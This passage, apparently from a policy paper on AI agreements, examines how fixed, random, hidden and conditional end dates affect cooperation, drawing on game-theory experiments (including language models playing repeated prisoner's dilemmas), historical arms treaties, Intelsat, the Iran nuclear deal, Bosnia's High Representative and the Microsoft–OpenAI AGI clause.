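Where only one player knew which round was last, that player used the knowledge to defect in it. A stolen end date would create the same danger in a treaty. The results for uninformed pairs are less certain because there were few of them, and most had chosen not to know the last round, so they may have been more trusting to begin with. When both players knew that the other had also refused the information, they cooperated in 56% of the first seven rounds, compared with 37% when neither knew this. With so few pairs, the difference was not reliable. Still, a hidden date might cause less anxiety if every treaty member could verify that the others had no access to it either.

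### Uncertain thresholds and burning candles

A conditional end can also leave members unsure how far they are from it. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested how groups behave when they don't know where a threshold lies. Players in groups of ten could pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster that would cost them all money. Most groups succeeded when they knew the fund had to reach 150 units, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Uncertainty about how costly the disaster would be did much less harm.

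Suppose the disaster would cost each player €15 and the fund stands at 149. If the threshold is known to be 150, one more unit saves the contributor the full €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth only 15 cents to the contributor. In a follow-up experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges. Groups often succeeded when the range was small, but almost always failed once it was wide enough.

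These results complicate the suggestion that drafters might keep a safety test's pass mark uncertain. Uncertainty about the mark can hide the end and help restraint if the members only wait for the joint body to pass. But if they must contribute researchers or money to reach the mark, uncertainty can make each contribution seem less worthwhile. The comparison with Barrett and Dannenberg applies only to this second case, because their threshold triggers a disaster, whereas reaching the pass mark would end an agreement. A lottery that starts only after the test is passed avoids this problem, because the pass mark can be public.

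Auctions provide some evidence about random closing times. In a candle auction, common in seventeenth-century England, people could bid until a short candle burned out. In an online auction with a fixed closing time, buyers often wait until the final seconds so rivals can't reply. Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2012), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, compared the two formats in the laboratory and found that bidders made serious bids earlier when the auction could stop at any moment.

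Sellers usually want early bids, but the equivalent in an AI agreement might be members keeping chips ready all the time, which is much less desirable.

The end of a candle auction can also be predicted. In September 1662, Samuel Pepys watched the English navy sell off old ships by candle and noticed that one man always managed to bid last. The man explained that the smoke sank just before the flame went out, so he could predict an ending that everyone else in the room thought was random. A member with good intelligence on a treaty's safety panel could have a similar advantage, whereas a draw from a secure randomness beacon gives no advance warning.

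### Language models as players

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Matches ended at random, and the chance of ending after each round varied between tournaments. After each tournament phase, strategies that had scored well became more common.

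The models responded very differently to these odds. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini almost never cooperated, while OpenAI's models almost always did. Under the tournament's standard payoffs, trigger strategies can support cooperation only if a match has at least a 50% chance of continuing, so Gemini's behaviour was closer to the theory. Claude was the most likely to resume cooperating after a partner defected. The models gave nearly 32,000 written explanations, many of which discussed how long the match was likely to last.

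Models can react just as sharply to a known ending, as some did in the last of ten rounds in the 2026 comparison mentioned earlier. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025) also used ten-round matches and found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. By contrast, people often forgive in experiments with uncertain evidence.

We can infer little from these results about how any particular government would act on an AI system's advice. The models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments are far weaker than current ones. They also played for points in a game described many times in their training data, whereas an adviser on a treaty would have intelligence reports, instructions from officials and a history of the countries involved. The same model might also give different advice if the question were worded differently.

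Human players in the experiments needed a dozen matches to learn how profitable it is to defect just before the end. No government will have a dozen AI agreements to practise on, but an AI adviser could explain the idea on the first day, which makes it less safe to assume that inexperience would delay defection. If both sides used the same model, each might expect the other to receive similar advice. That could steady cooperation if the ending were random but speed up its collapse before a fixed date. Experimenters could test this by giving human negotiators AI advisers and varying the ending.

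### From students to governments

Participants in laboratory experiments usually play for small sums. The students in Dal Bó's experiment earned about $19 each for an hour's work. The small stakes are less of a problem than the relative sizes of the payoffs. In the games that Embrey and colleagues collected, cheating a cooperator for one round gained a player at most four times what a round of mutual cooperation was worth compared with mutual defection. In the restraint game with a lasting prize of 17, the first player to cheat gains nine times as much and keeps the prize whatever happens next.

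Embrey and colleagues' measure of trust shows that members of a fixed-term agreement need less trust to try restraint when the term is longer. In a five-year agreement, restraint throughout earns each member 10 points, while seizing the prize on the first day earns 20, so no amount of trust makes restraint worth trying. In a 12-year agreement, restraint is worth trying if a member sees at least a 20% chance that the other will cooperate throughout. In a 20-year agreement, the threshold is about 5%. Their experiment suggests that such differences strongly affect how people begin. It can't show how a government would act in the final years, when the prize would still be available but little time for cooperation would remain.

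The experiments described here also never let players hide a breach for many rounds while building an advantage that nobody could later take away. Most players learned after every round exactly what their partner had done, and even Wilson and Wu's players always saw the result of the joint project. An experimenter could add secrecy and a lasting advantage fairly easily, for example by paying a large bonus to any player who defected secretly for five rounds before an inspector noticed. The experiment would then be much closer to the problem of secret training.

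Governments also make decisions in groups, with staff to work out what the other side will do. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which pairs of students discussed each move and then played as a team. Teams defected earlier than individuals, and cooperation unravelled faster, though it never disappeared. In their discussions, teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing. Officials might reason further ahead, which would probably lead them to defect even earlier if they knew the final year.

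For fixed endings, the theory underestimates cooperation in the early rounds. Backward induction predicts none, yet 88% of experienced players cooperated in the first round of Embrey and colleagues' most favourable game. The prediction is much more accurate for the last round, where cooperation fell to 3%. For random endings, full cooperation is theoretically possible above the threshold, but Dal Bó's players cooperated far less than that. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) still consider it unclear exactly what people do in such games. A lottery is therefore likely to make less difference in practice than in the models, and most of its benefit should come near the time when a fixed agreement would have ended.

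A few more percentage points of cooperation may help a lot in a market or a shared fishery. But if a single secret project can win a lasting lead, an agreement needs every member to show restraint almost every year, and no ending tested on students has produced that. Most of the students, however, were strangers who could not talk, write rules or punish cheating outside the game. Governments can do all three, so the low cooperation rates are a poor forecast for a treaty. The differences between fixed, random and hidden endings are probably a better guide.

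## Arms agreements with fixed, renewable or open-ended terms

Unlike the students in these experiments, governments can decide how long an agreement will bind them. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, mostly from the last three decades of the twentieth century, and more than half have a limited duration. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) breaks this down by subject, and its chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* counts how many agreements contain each type of clause. A withdrawal clause lets a member leave, while an escape clause lets it set aside some obligations for a time.

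| Feature | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Limited duration, economic agreements | Over 80% |
| Limited duration, environmental agreements | Just over half |
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
| Escape clause | 19% |
| No time limit, withdrawal clause or escape clause | About 6% (13 agreements) |

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports a study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 treaties, most of them between two states. Of these, 60% had a withdrawal clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. When a treaty required notice of withdrawal, the period was most often twelve or six months. The four months that Finke recommends for an AI agreement would be shorter than most of these periods.

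Governments often choose a known end date, which suggests that it is less destructive than backward induction implies. Koremenos argues that a limited term can make a commitment more credible, and gives the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 as an example. Brazil wanted to lock in its large export quota, while African producers expected to grow. Both could accept fixed quotas for a few years because they would then renegotiate, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Open-ended agreements can also take longer to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that they took twice as long as agreements with a time limit.

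But most of these agreements are a weak test of end-game defection, because members had little temptation to cheat. A working paper by Koremenos (2009), also called *The Continent of International Law*, uses an earlier version of the data that covers 145 agreements. Coders found a serious incentive to defect in only 27% of them, and in about six of the 25 security agreements.

Members may also expect to renew. Suppose the five-year restraint game has a probability r of renewal on the same terms each time it expires, and that a breach rules renewal out. In the last year, a member that defects gains 1 but loses an expected 10r / (1 − r) from future terms, so restraint holds if r is at least 1/11, or about 9%. If defecting also wins a lasting prize of 17, r must be at least 64%. An expiry date can therefore be fairly harmless in a coffee agreement that members will probably renew, but much more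 dangerous in an arms agreement that they expect to lapse.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan's total battleship tonnage could be only three-fifths of the American or British total.

Article XXIII of the Washington Naval Treaty, printed in full in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in effect set a guaranteed minimum term followed by an open-ended one. The treaty would remain in force until 31 December 1936. If no member had given notice by two years before that date, it would continue until two years after one did. Notice from one member would end it for all of them.

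Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it on the earliest possible date, 31 December 1936. Time reported that the whole world had long expected the notice. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, under which the three largest navies had put off building new battleships, would end on the same day. Every member therefore knew two years ahead when both treaties would end, and backward induction predicts the most cheating when the end date is known.

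The members mostly prepared instead:

| Action | Date | Breach or preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan builds heavy cruisers about 1,000 tons over the limit | Late 1920s | Breach |
| Japan starts cruisers with 6-inch turrets that it can later replace with 8-inch ones | From 1931 | Permitted preparation |
| Italy lays down two battleships several thousand tons over the limit | October 1934 | Breach |
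| Japan begins design studies for the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons | Autumn 1934 | Permitted preparation |
| Britain orders two new battleships | July 1936 | Permitted preparation |
| Britain lays down both of them | 1 January 1937 | Treaties over |
| Japan lays down the *Yamato* | November 1937 | Treaties over |

The drafters had foreseen some preparation, so Article XIV barred members from fitting out merchant ships for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. But the treaty did not restrict design work, and Japan got around the rule on conversions by using naval support ships. In December 1934 it laid down the *Tsurugizaki*, a submarine tender that could later be turned into an aircraft carrier.

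The breaches in the table began long before the agreements neared their end. They mostly concerned tonnage, which foreign observers could not measure accurately. By contrast, a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so a navy would have gained little by starting an illegal one a few months before an agreement ended. An AI developer could gain much more from a secret training run that takes a few months.

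Japan left for reasons other than the expiry date. Its naval leaders resented the three-fifths ratio, and the country had already seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. Article XXIII probably determined only when Japan left. Britain also had other reasons to build, including German rearmament and the age of its fleet, but the expiry of the treaties is the only plausible explanation for why it laid down two battleships on New Year's Day.

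A lottery would have prevented Britain from choosing that day in advance, but it probably would not have stopped the design work in either country. Under the earlier rule, a member prepares when hA is greater than k, and a team of naval architects cost very little per year compared with the value of having a battleship design ready.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The first long pause in nuclear testing is the closest case to an arms agreement with an uncertain end. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused without signing an agreement. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too.

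A year later, Eisenhower extended the American pause in nuclear testing to the end of 1959, and the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States would be free to test from the new year but would give notice first. The pause then continued with no fixed end date.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that nuclear testing would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected at the meeting, which he describes in his memoirs. Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva while the scientists prepared the tests. The government announced its decision at the end of August and tested on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in just over two months, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever.

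The United States resumed underground tests in Nevada within two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until late April 1962. In a television address that March, President Kennedy argued that the country could not simply stay ready to test, because leading scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen and large laboratories could not stand by indefinitely waiting for another country to break an agreement. He also ruled out any further moratorium without inspection.

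In the terms of the earlier model, readiness cost the United States more each year than it cost the Soviet Union, which could order its scientists to prepare and keep the work secret. The uncertain end therefore discouraged preparation mainly on the American side. (American laboratories did not stop entirely. At Los Alamos, scientists carried out a few dozen experiments with extremely small nuclear yields during the pause.)

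The moratorium covered only explosions, so the preparations did not break a promise. The first Soviet test did, unless one accepts the Soviet argument that France's tests in 1960 and 1961 counted as Western tests.

The moratorium is still a poor test of a lottery. Khrushchev decided when it would end, so the date was uncertain only for the other side. He ended it in the summer of the Berlin crisis, when Soviet weapons designers had new devices they wanted to test, and he might well have broken a pause with a fixed end too. The case is better evidence against agreements that any member can leave without notice or inspection. A random draw would have helped only if it had stopped Khrushchev from leaving before the draw.

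The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no time limit, but a member could withdraw on three months' notice. To win support in the Senate, Kennedy promised to keep the country ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The United States spent money on this readiness for years, including on test facilities at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. Kennedy had called permanent readiness unworkable a year before the treaty, but the United States accepted its cost under this open-ended agreement.

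### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, came into force in February 2011 and allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads. It had a ten-year term, which the two governments could extend once, by no more than five years. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, they agreed to extend it by the full five years. That used up the only extension, so February 2026 became the final end date.

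Russia stopped taking part long before then. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, it suspended its participation but promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired. The United States then stopped sharing most of its own data.

The limits seem to have roughly held until the treaty ended. In a report on 2024, the US State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Without inspections, neither side could be sure of the other's compliance.

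The United States also clearly prepared for the treaty to expire. To comply with it, the country had disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to adapt submarine tubes for additional missiles, but barred the navy from committing the money before 1 March 2026, after the treaty's expiry on 5 February. Neither side had destroyed all the warheads it removed from its missiles, so both could add some back fairly quickly.

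Shortly before New START expired, President Trump promised to "do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a new deal that included China (Kommersant, 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, roughly: "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good"). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

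Little came of this. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has little reason to accept limits, since it is estimated to have just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

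Each government blames the end of New START on the other's plans. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reports a Russian envoy's claim that Washington let the treaty lapse to use its spare nuclear capacity. Sputnik is Russian state media, and Russia had spare capacity as well. Still, the complaint illustrates how permitted preparation can look suspect to a rival, even if the side doing it regards it as insurance.

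New START therefore offers little evidence that a known end date prompts a wave of breaches beforehand. Russia suspended its participation three years before the treaty was due to expire, more because of Ukraine than because of the end date. But the fixed term did do damage, because the limits ended automatically when relations were too poor to replace them. Under an open-ended treaty, one of the governments would have had to withdraw to end the limits, which might have been harder politically than letting them expire.

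### Making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and every other member promised not to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted an unlimited term, but Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up the option of nuclear weapons permanently. Koremenos cites these negotiations as an example of states choosing a limited term because they could not foresee how an agreement would work out.

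Under the unusual compromise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a conference would decide by majority after 25 years whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not simply let the treaty end in 1995. Members had little reason to expect an imminent collapse, and they did not rush to leave. South Africa joined in 1991 after giving up its nuclear weapons, and China and France joined in 1992.

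The nuclear powers and their allies argued that another fixed period would encourage hedging. If a state thought its neighbours might be free to build weapons in 2020, it would want the materials and expertise to do the same, and its preparations would alarm those neighbours. This is essentially the argument about end-game defection. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year periods, because each renewal would give them a chance to demand progress on disarmament.

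By the end of the conference, more than a hundred states had backed an indefinite extension, enough for a majority. To avoid a divisive vote, the nuclear powers also accepted a set of commitments:

- a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years
- a treaty banning all nuclear tests, to be ready by 1996
- talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons
- "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals
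- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Events since then support the position of the states that wanted to keep their leverage. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The talks on weapons material have stalled for decades, and the Middle East still has no such zone. Non-nuclear members can complain at each review conference, but they can no longer refuse to renew. An exclusive AI arrangement could create the same problem if most members permanently gave up their own development in return for benefits that the host countries had only promised. Yet it is hard to know whether the threat of non-renewal would have produced more disarmament, since most members also wanted the treaty for their own security.

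### How members leave open-ended agreements

Removing the end date did not stop defection from the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and left in 2003, although many members do not accept that its withdrawal was valid. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty also permits civilian uranium enrichment, which can bring a member close to a weapon without breaching the treaty. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was meant to close this gap for one country.

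Other open-ended arms treaties have ended when a member left. The notice period then created a known last day, and members used the time before it to prepare. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no time limit, but the United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002. Two days later, work began on missile-defence silos at Fort Greely in Alaska.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, ended in much the same way on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. The United States said it had left because Russia had secretly developed and deployed a banned missile years earlier, which Russia denied. If the American account is right, the treaty's open-ended term did not prevent a serious secret breach, even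 when no end was in sight.

In both cases the United States prepared openly but waited for the treaty to lapse before doing what the treaty had banned. This only partly fits the earlier theory, because backward induction predicts defection throughout a notice period. A state that has given lawful notice may prefer to wait a few months rather than face the political consequences of a breach. A government would have much less reason to wait if it expected a decisive lead from starting an AI project six months early.

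Comparing how long treaties survive does not measure the effect of an open-ended term, because states choose the term and may choose an open-ended one for agreements they already expect to keep. Koremenos points out that the United States has joined several human rights agreements of unlimited duration that demand little of it. The coffee agreements expired and had to be renegotiated, but she suggests they may have involved a deeper commitment.

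## Arrangements that ended, or were meant to end, on a condition

The arms agreements above ran for a set term or until a party withdrew. Four other arrangements were supposed to end, wholly or partly, once a condition was met: the interim agreement that created Intelsat, the Iran nuclear deal, the international supervision of Bosnia, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Only Intelsat's interim agreement ended roughly as its drafters had planned. In the other three, the condition was never met, and the parties argued over it, waited for it or negotiated its removal.

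### Intelsat's temporary rules

The 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) set up a single satellite system under temporary rules. Article IX required the governing committee to recommend permanent rules "within one year after the initial global system becomes operational", and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The United States would then call a conference within three months, and the members would try to have the permanent rules in force by 1 January 1970.

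Only the recommendations had a firm deadline. Under Article XV, the temporary rules stayed in effect until permanent ones replaced them, however long that took. This favoured the United States, whose initial 60% share of the votes could never fall below 50.5%, no matter how many countries joined. The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), could take effect only if two-thirds of the members approved it and together held two-thirds of the investment shares. The United States could therefore have kept the temporary rules in effect by refusing to sign a permanent agreement. Other members could have left on three months' notice, but few had an alternative.

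The deadline came before the condition was met. The committee reported in December 1968, and Intelsat did not reach every continent until 1969. Forethought describes the three conferences that followed. The first, in February and March 1969, set the agenda and the voting procedure, and a smaller committee spent the rest of the year reducing the number of proposals. At the second, in early 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft. The third agreed the text in May 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years late.

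Abbott Washburn, who took part in the talks, told COMSAT History that the key issue was how far the United States would let Intelsat become an international organisation instead of an American-dominated one. He thought this was one reason the talks took so long. The delay let the United States keep its majority for three extra years, but that doesn't prove it stalled on purpose.

The permanent rules capped any member's vote on the new board at 40% and divided the excess equally among the others. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, whatever their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three allies to block the second, so it had lost its veto. It lost management of the system more slowly, because Comsat, the American company that had run the satellites since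 1964, kept a management contract for six more years.

### Europe prepares a rival

Europeans began work on their own system well before the talks opened. France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites to cover Europe, most of Africa and parts of the Americas. They planned to launch the first in late 1969, just before the permanent rules were due to take effect.

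The two governments called the project purely experimental, hoping this would qualify it for American technical help. Within a few months, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), its sponsors unofficially admitted that they saw it as the first phase of an operational system. They also intended to press for regional systems in Intelsat's permanent charter. Symphonie was permitted preparation in the sense used here, because an experimental satellite took no traffic from Intelsat but gave its builders most of what they would need to take traffic later.

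The timing suggests that the coming renegotiation influenced the project, but France and West Germany also had other motives. The CIA thought that one of their main motives was to catch up with American aerospace technology, and that both governments also wanted a larger share of Intelsat's contracts. Firms outside the United States won none of the work on Intelsat's first generation of satellites and between 28% and 37% of the work on the fourth.

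Symphonie was a disappointment as a rival system. By 1970 its planned cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million and its first launch had slipped to mid-1973. A rule that French and German firms must get equal amounts of work contributed to the delay. The European rocket meant to carry the satellites then failed. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* recounts that the satellites flew from Cape Canaveral, Florida, in December 1974 and August 1975, and only after France and West Germany had confirmed to the United States that the project was experimental.

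Symphonie was more useful as a bargaining chip. The CIA attributed Intelsat's acceptance of regional systems to pressure from Symphonie's backers, other European countries and Japan. Under Article XIV of the permanent agreement, a member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, where each country had one vote, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly then gave its findings as recommendations.

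This wording left open which side needed the votes. In October 1970 the American official U. Alexis Johnson had told the Europeans that the United States would launch their satellites unless Intelsat made a negative finding. Substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the Assembly, so the Europeans could hope for a launch unless two-thirds voted against them. Three months later, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson proposed to support the opposite reading, in which a regional system needed two-thirds in favor, so a proposal with half the votes would fail instead of succeeding.

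The United States could insist on its own reading because it controlled the rockets. Since 1965 its policy had been to refuse help that would significantly encourage rival communications satellites. This control held Europe back for several years, but it also helped persuade European governments in July 1973 to build their own launcher, Ariane, which later took a majority of the commercial market. In an AI agreement, a supplier of advanced chips could similarly delay the other members' preparations by withholding chips, but this would give those members a reason to make their own.

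Europe's preparations did little harm to the interim agreement because the first Symphonie satellite launched nearly two years after the agreement ended. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, and serious regional competition came only in the 1980s. A member preparing a rival AI project would probably need much less time than Europe did.

### The Iran nuclear deal

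In a deal reached in July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Every major restriction had a fixed end date. Some would end sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitored the deal, reached its "broader conclusion" that "all nuclear material in Iran remains in peaceful activities".

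| Provision | Fixed end | Earlier end on the broader conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| UN restrictions on conventional arms sales | October 2020 | Yes |
| UN restrictions on missile technology, and some remaining sanctions | October 2023 | Yes |
| The other parties' right to restore UN sanctions | October 2025 | No |
| Limit of 5,060 working centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant | January 2026 | No |
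| Limits on the purity and quantity of enriched uranium | January 2031 | No |

The condition could therefore free Iran early from restrictions on arms and missiles, but not from the limits on enrichment. This gave Iran a reason to help the inspectors, but nobody could end the enrichment limits early by pressuring the inspectors. The drafters also tried to make the end of the limits less abrupt. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make a few hundred advanced centrifuges a year without rotors, the essential moving part.

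The IAEA uses the same test for many countries. It must find no sign that a state has diverted declared nuclear material or has undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. This takes years even when the state cooperates fully. Japan waited more than four years after giving inspectors the necessary access.

In Iran's case the IAEA never came close to declaring the condition met. Its reports show that Iran largely kept to the nuclear limits until 2018, when President Trump took the United States out of the deal. One of his complaints was that the limits would expire. The known end date helped turn him against the deal more than seven years before the first enrichment limit was due to lapse, though it did not tempt Iran to cheat early.

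Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it withdrew the wider access that inspectors need for a broader conclusion, and in April it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran committed these breaches openly and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal, so they are poor evidence of end-game defection.

The UN restrictions still lapsed on their fixed dates, those on arms in October 2020 and those on missiles in October 2023, when Iran was far outside the nuclear limits. Britain, France, Germany and the European Union responded by keeping sanctions of their own that they had promised to lift in October 2023.

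### A race to use the penalty

Under the last of the UN provisions, a party to the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a vote, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. The power to restore sanctions this way would expire on 18 October 2025.

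Britain, France and Germany had threatened for years to restore UN sanctions on Iran. As their power to do so neared its expiry, they had to decide whether to use it, and the 30-day wait meant they had to start by the middle of September. They also had reason to finish before October, when Russia would chair the Security Council. They gave notice on 28 August, but offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and reopened talks with the United States.

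No agreement followed. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the final date. Iran, Russia and China rejected their return as unlawful and declared in October that the whole UN arrangement had expired on schedule.

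The expiry explains why the three European governments acted in those particular weeks, but it was not the only reason for their decision. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had then further cut back its cooperation with the inspectors. An approaching end date can hurry the members who punish as well as those who cheat, because the punishers are about to lose their strongest penalty. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this by letting penalties for earlier breaches outlast the agreement.

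### Bosnia's High Representative

The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 ended the war in Bosnia and created the post of High Representative, an international official who oversees the civilian side of the peace. Since 1997 the holder has claimed the power to impose laws and dismiss elected officials. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international organisations, supervises the office through a smaller Steering Board.

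In 2006 the Council planned to close the office on 30 June 2007. It then postponed the closure by a year, and in February 2008 it replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions. The objectives were:

- a settlement dividing public property between the central state and other levels of government
- a settlement on military property
- full implementation of the ruling on Brčko, a district that both sides in the war had claimed
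- stable public finances
- an established rule of law, shown by certain laws and strategies

Bosnia also had to sign an association agreement with the European Union, and the Steering Board had to assess the country positively, based on "full compliance with the Dayton Peace Agreement".

Bosnia signed the European agreement in June 2008 and soon adopted most of the financial and legal measures on the list. The international supervisor in Brčko suspended operations in 2012. But the property settlements have delayed the whole process. Leaders of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, claim the public property on its territory, but the Constitutional Court ruled in 2012 that it belongs to the central state. Republika Srpska passed its own property law in 2022, and High Representative Christian Schmidt suspended it.

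The number of requirements is part of the problem. If each of seven independent requirements has an 80% chance of being met within ten years, the chance of meeting all seven in that period is only about 21%. In Bosnia the requirements are also far from independent, because a dispute over property can lead one side to defy the central state, which gives the Steering Board a reason to withhold its positive assessment.

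The local parties also have little reason to finish the list. Republika Srpska's leaders want the office closed, but they would have to give up property claims to achieve it. Many Bosniak politicians see the office as protection against the country's break-up, so if they compromised on property, they would lose some of their own claims and bring the office closer to closing. Milorad Dodik, who led Republika Srpska for most of this period, often demanded that the High Representative leave while threatening secession, and these threats strengthened the case for keeping the office open.

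At the end of 2025, nearly 18 years after the Council set these conditions, the office was still open. Russia and Republika Srpska call Schmidt's appointment illegitimate because the Security Council never endorsed it. In July 2021 Russia and China proposed a Security Council resolution to close the office within a year, but the other 13 members abstained. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law and has less at stake, warned in 2005 that an unelected official with such powers was hard to reconcile with democracy and called for phasing out those powers.

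The Western governments on the Steering Board reply that the conditions protect the peace, and that a fixed date would reward anyone willing to wait. They may be right, but few countries could show "full compliance" with their own constitutions, and the standard lets the Board keep the office open as long as it sees a danger.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the meaning of AGI

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this condition from the 2019 announcement onward.

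Under a rule VentureBeat quoted from OpenAI, the company's six-member nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is vague enough that two honest experts could easily disagree by several years about when a system meets it.

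A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold. The technology publication The Information found in company documents that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but a system can be extremely capable without being very profitable. The threshold also depended on the ability to generate profits, so somebody would still have had to forecast them.

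The profit test probably made an early end unlikely. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI did not then expect its first annual profit until 2029. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is right, the condition had little chance of cutting off Microsoft's access before the 2030 date did. The source's claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statements that AGI was excluded, and outsiders could not check it because the 2023 contract was secret.

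The condition was valuable to OpenAI even if it was never met. Fortune (2025) described the right to declare AGI as a possible source of leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly feared a premature declaration. This is a simple case of the manipulated-condition problem, because the party that judged whether the condition had been met would also gain from ending the arrangement.

### From an expert panel to fixed dates

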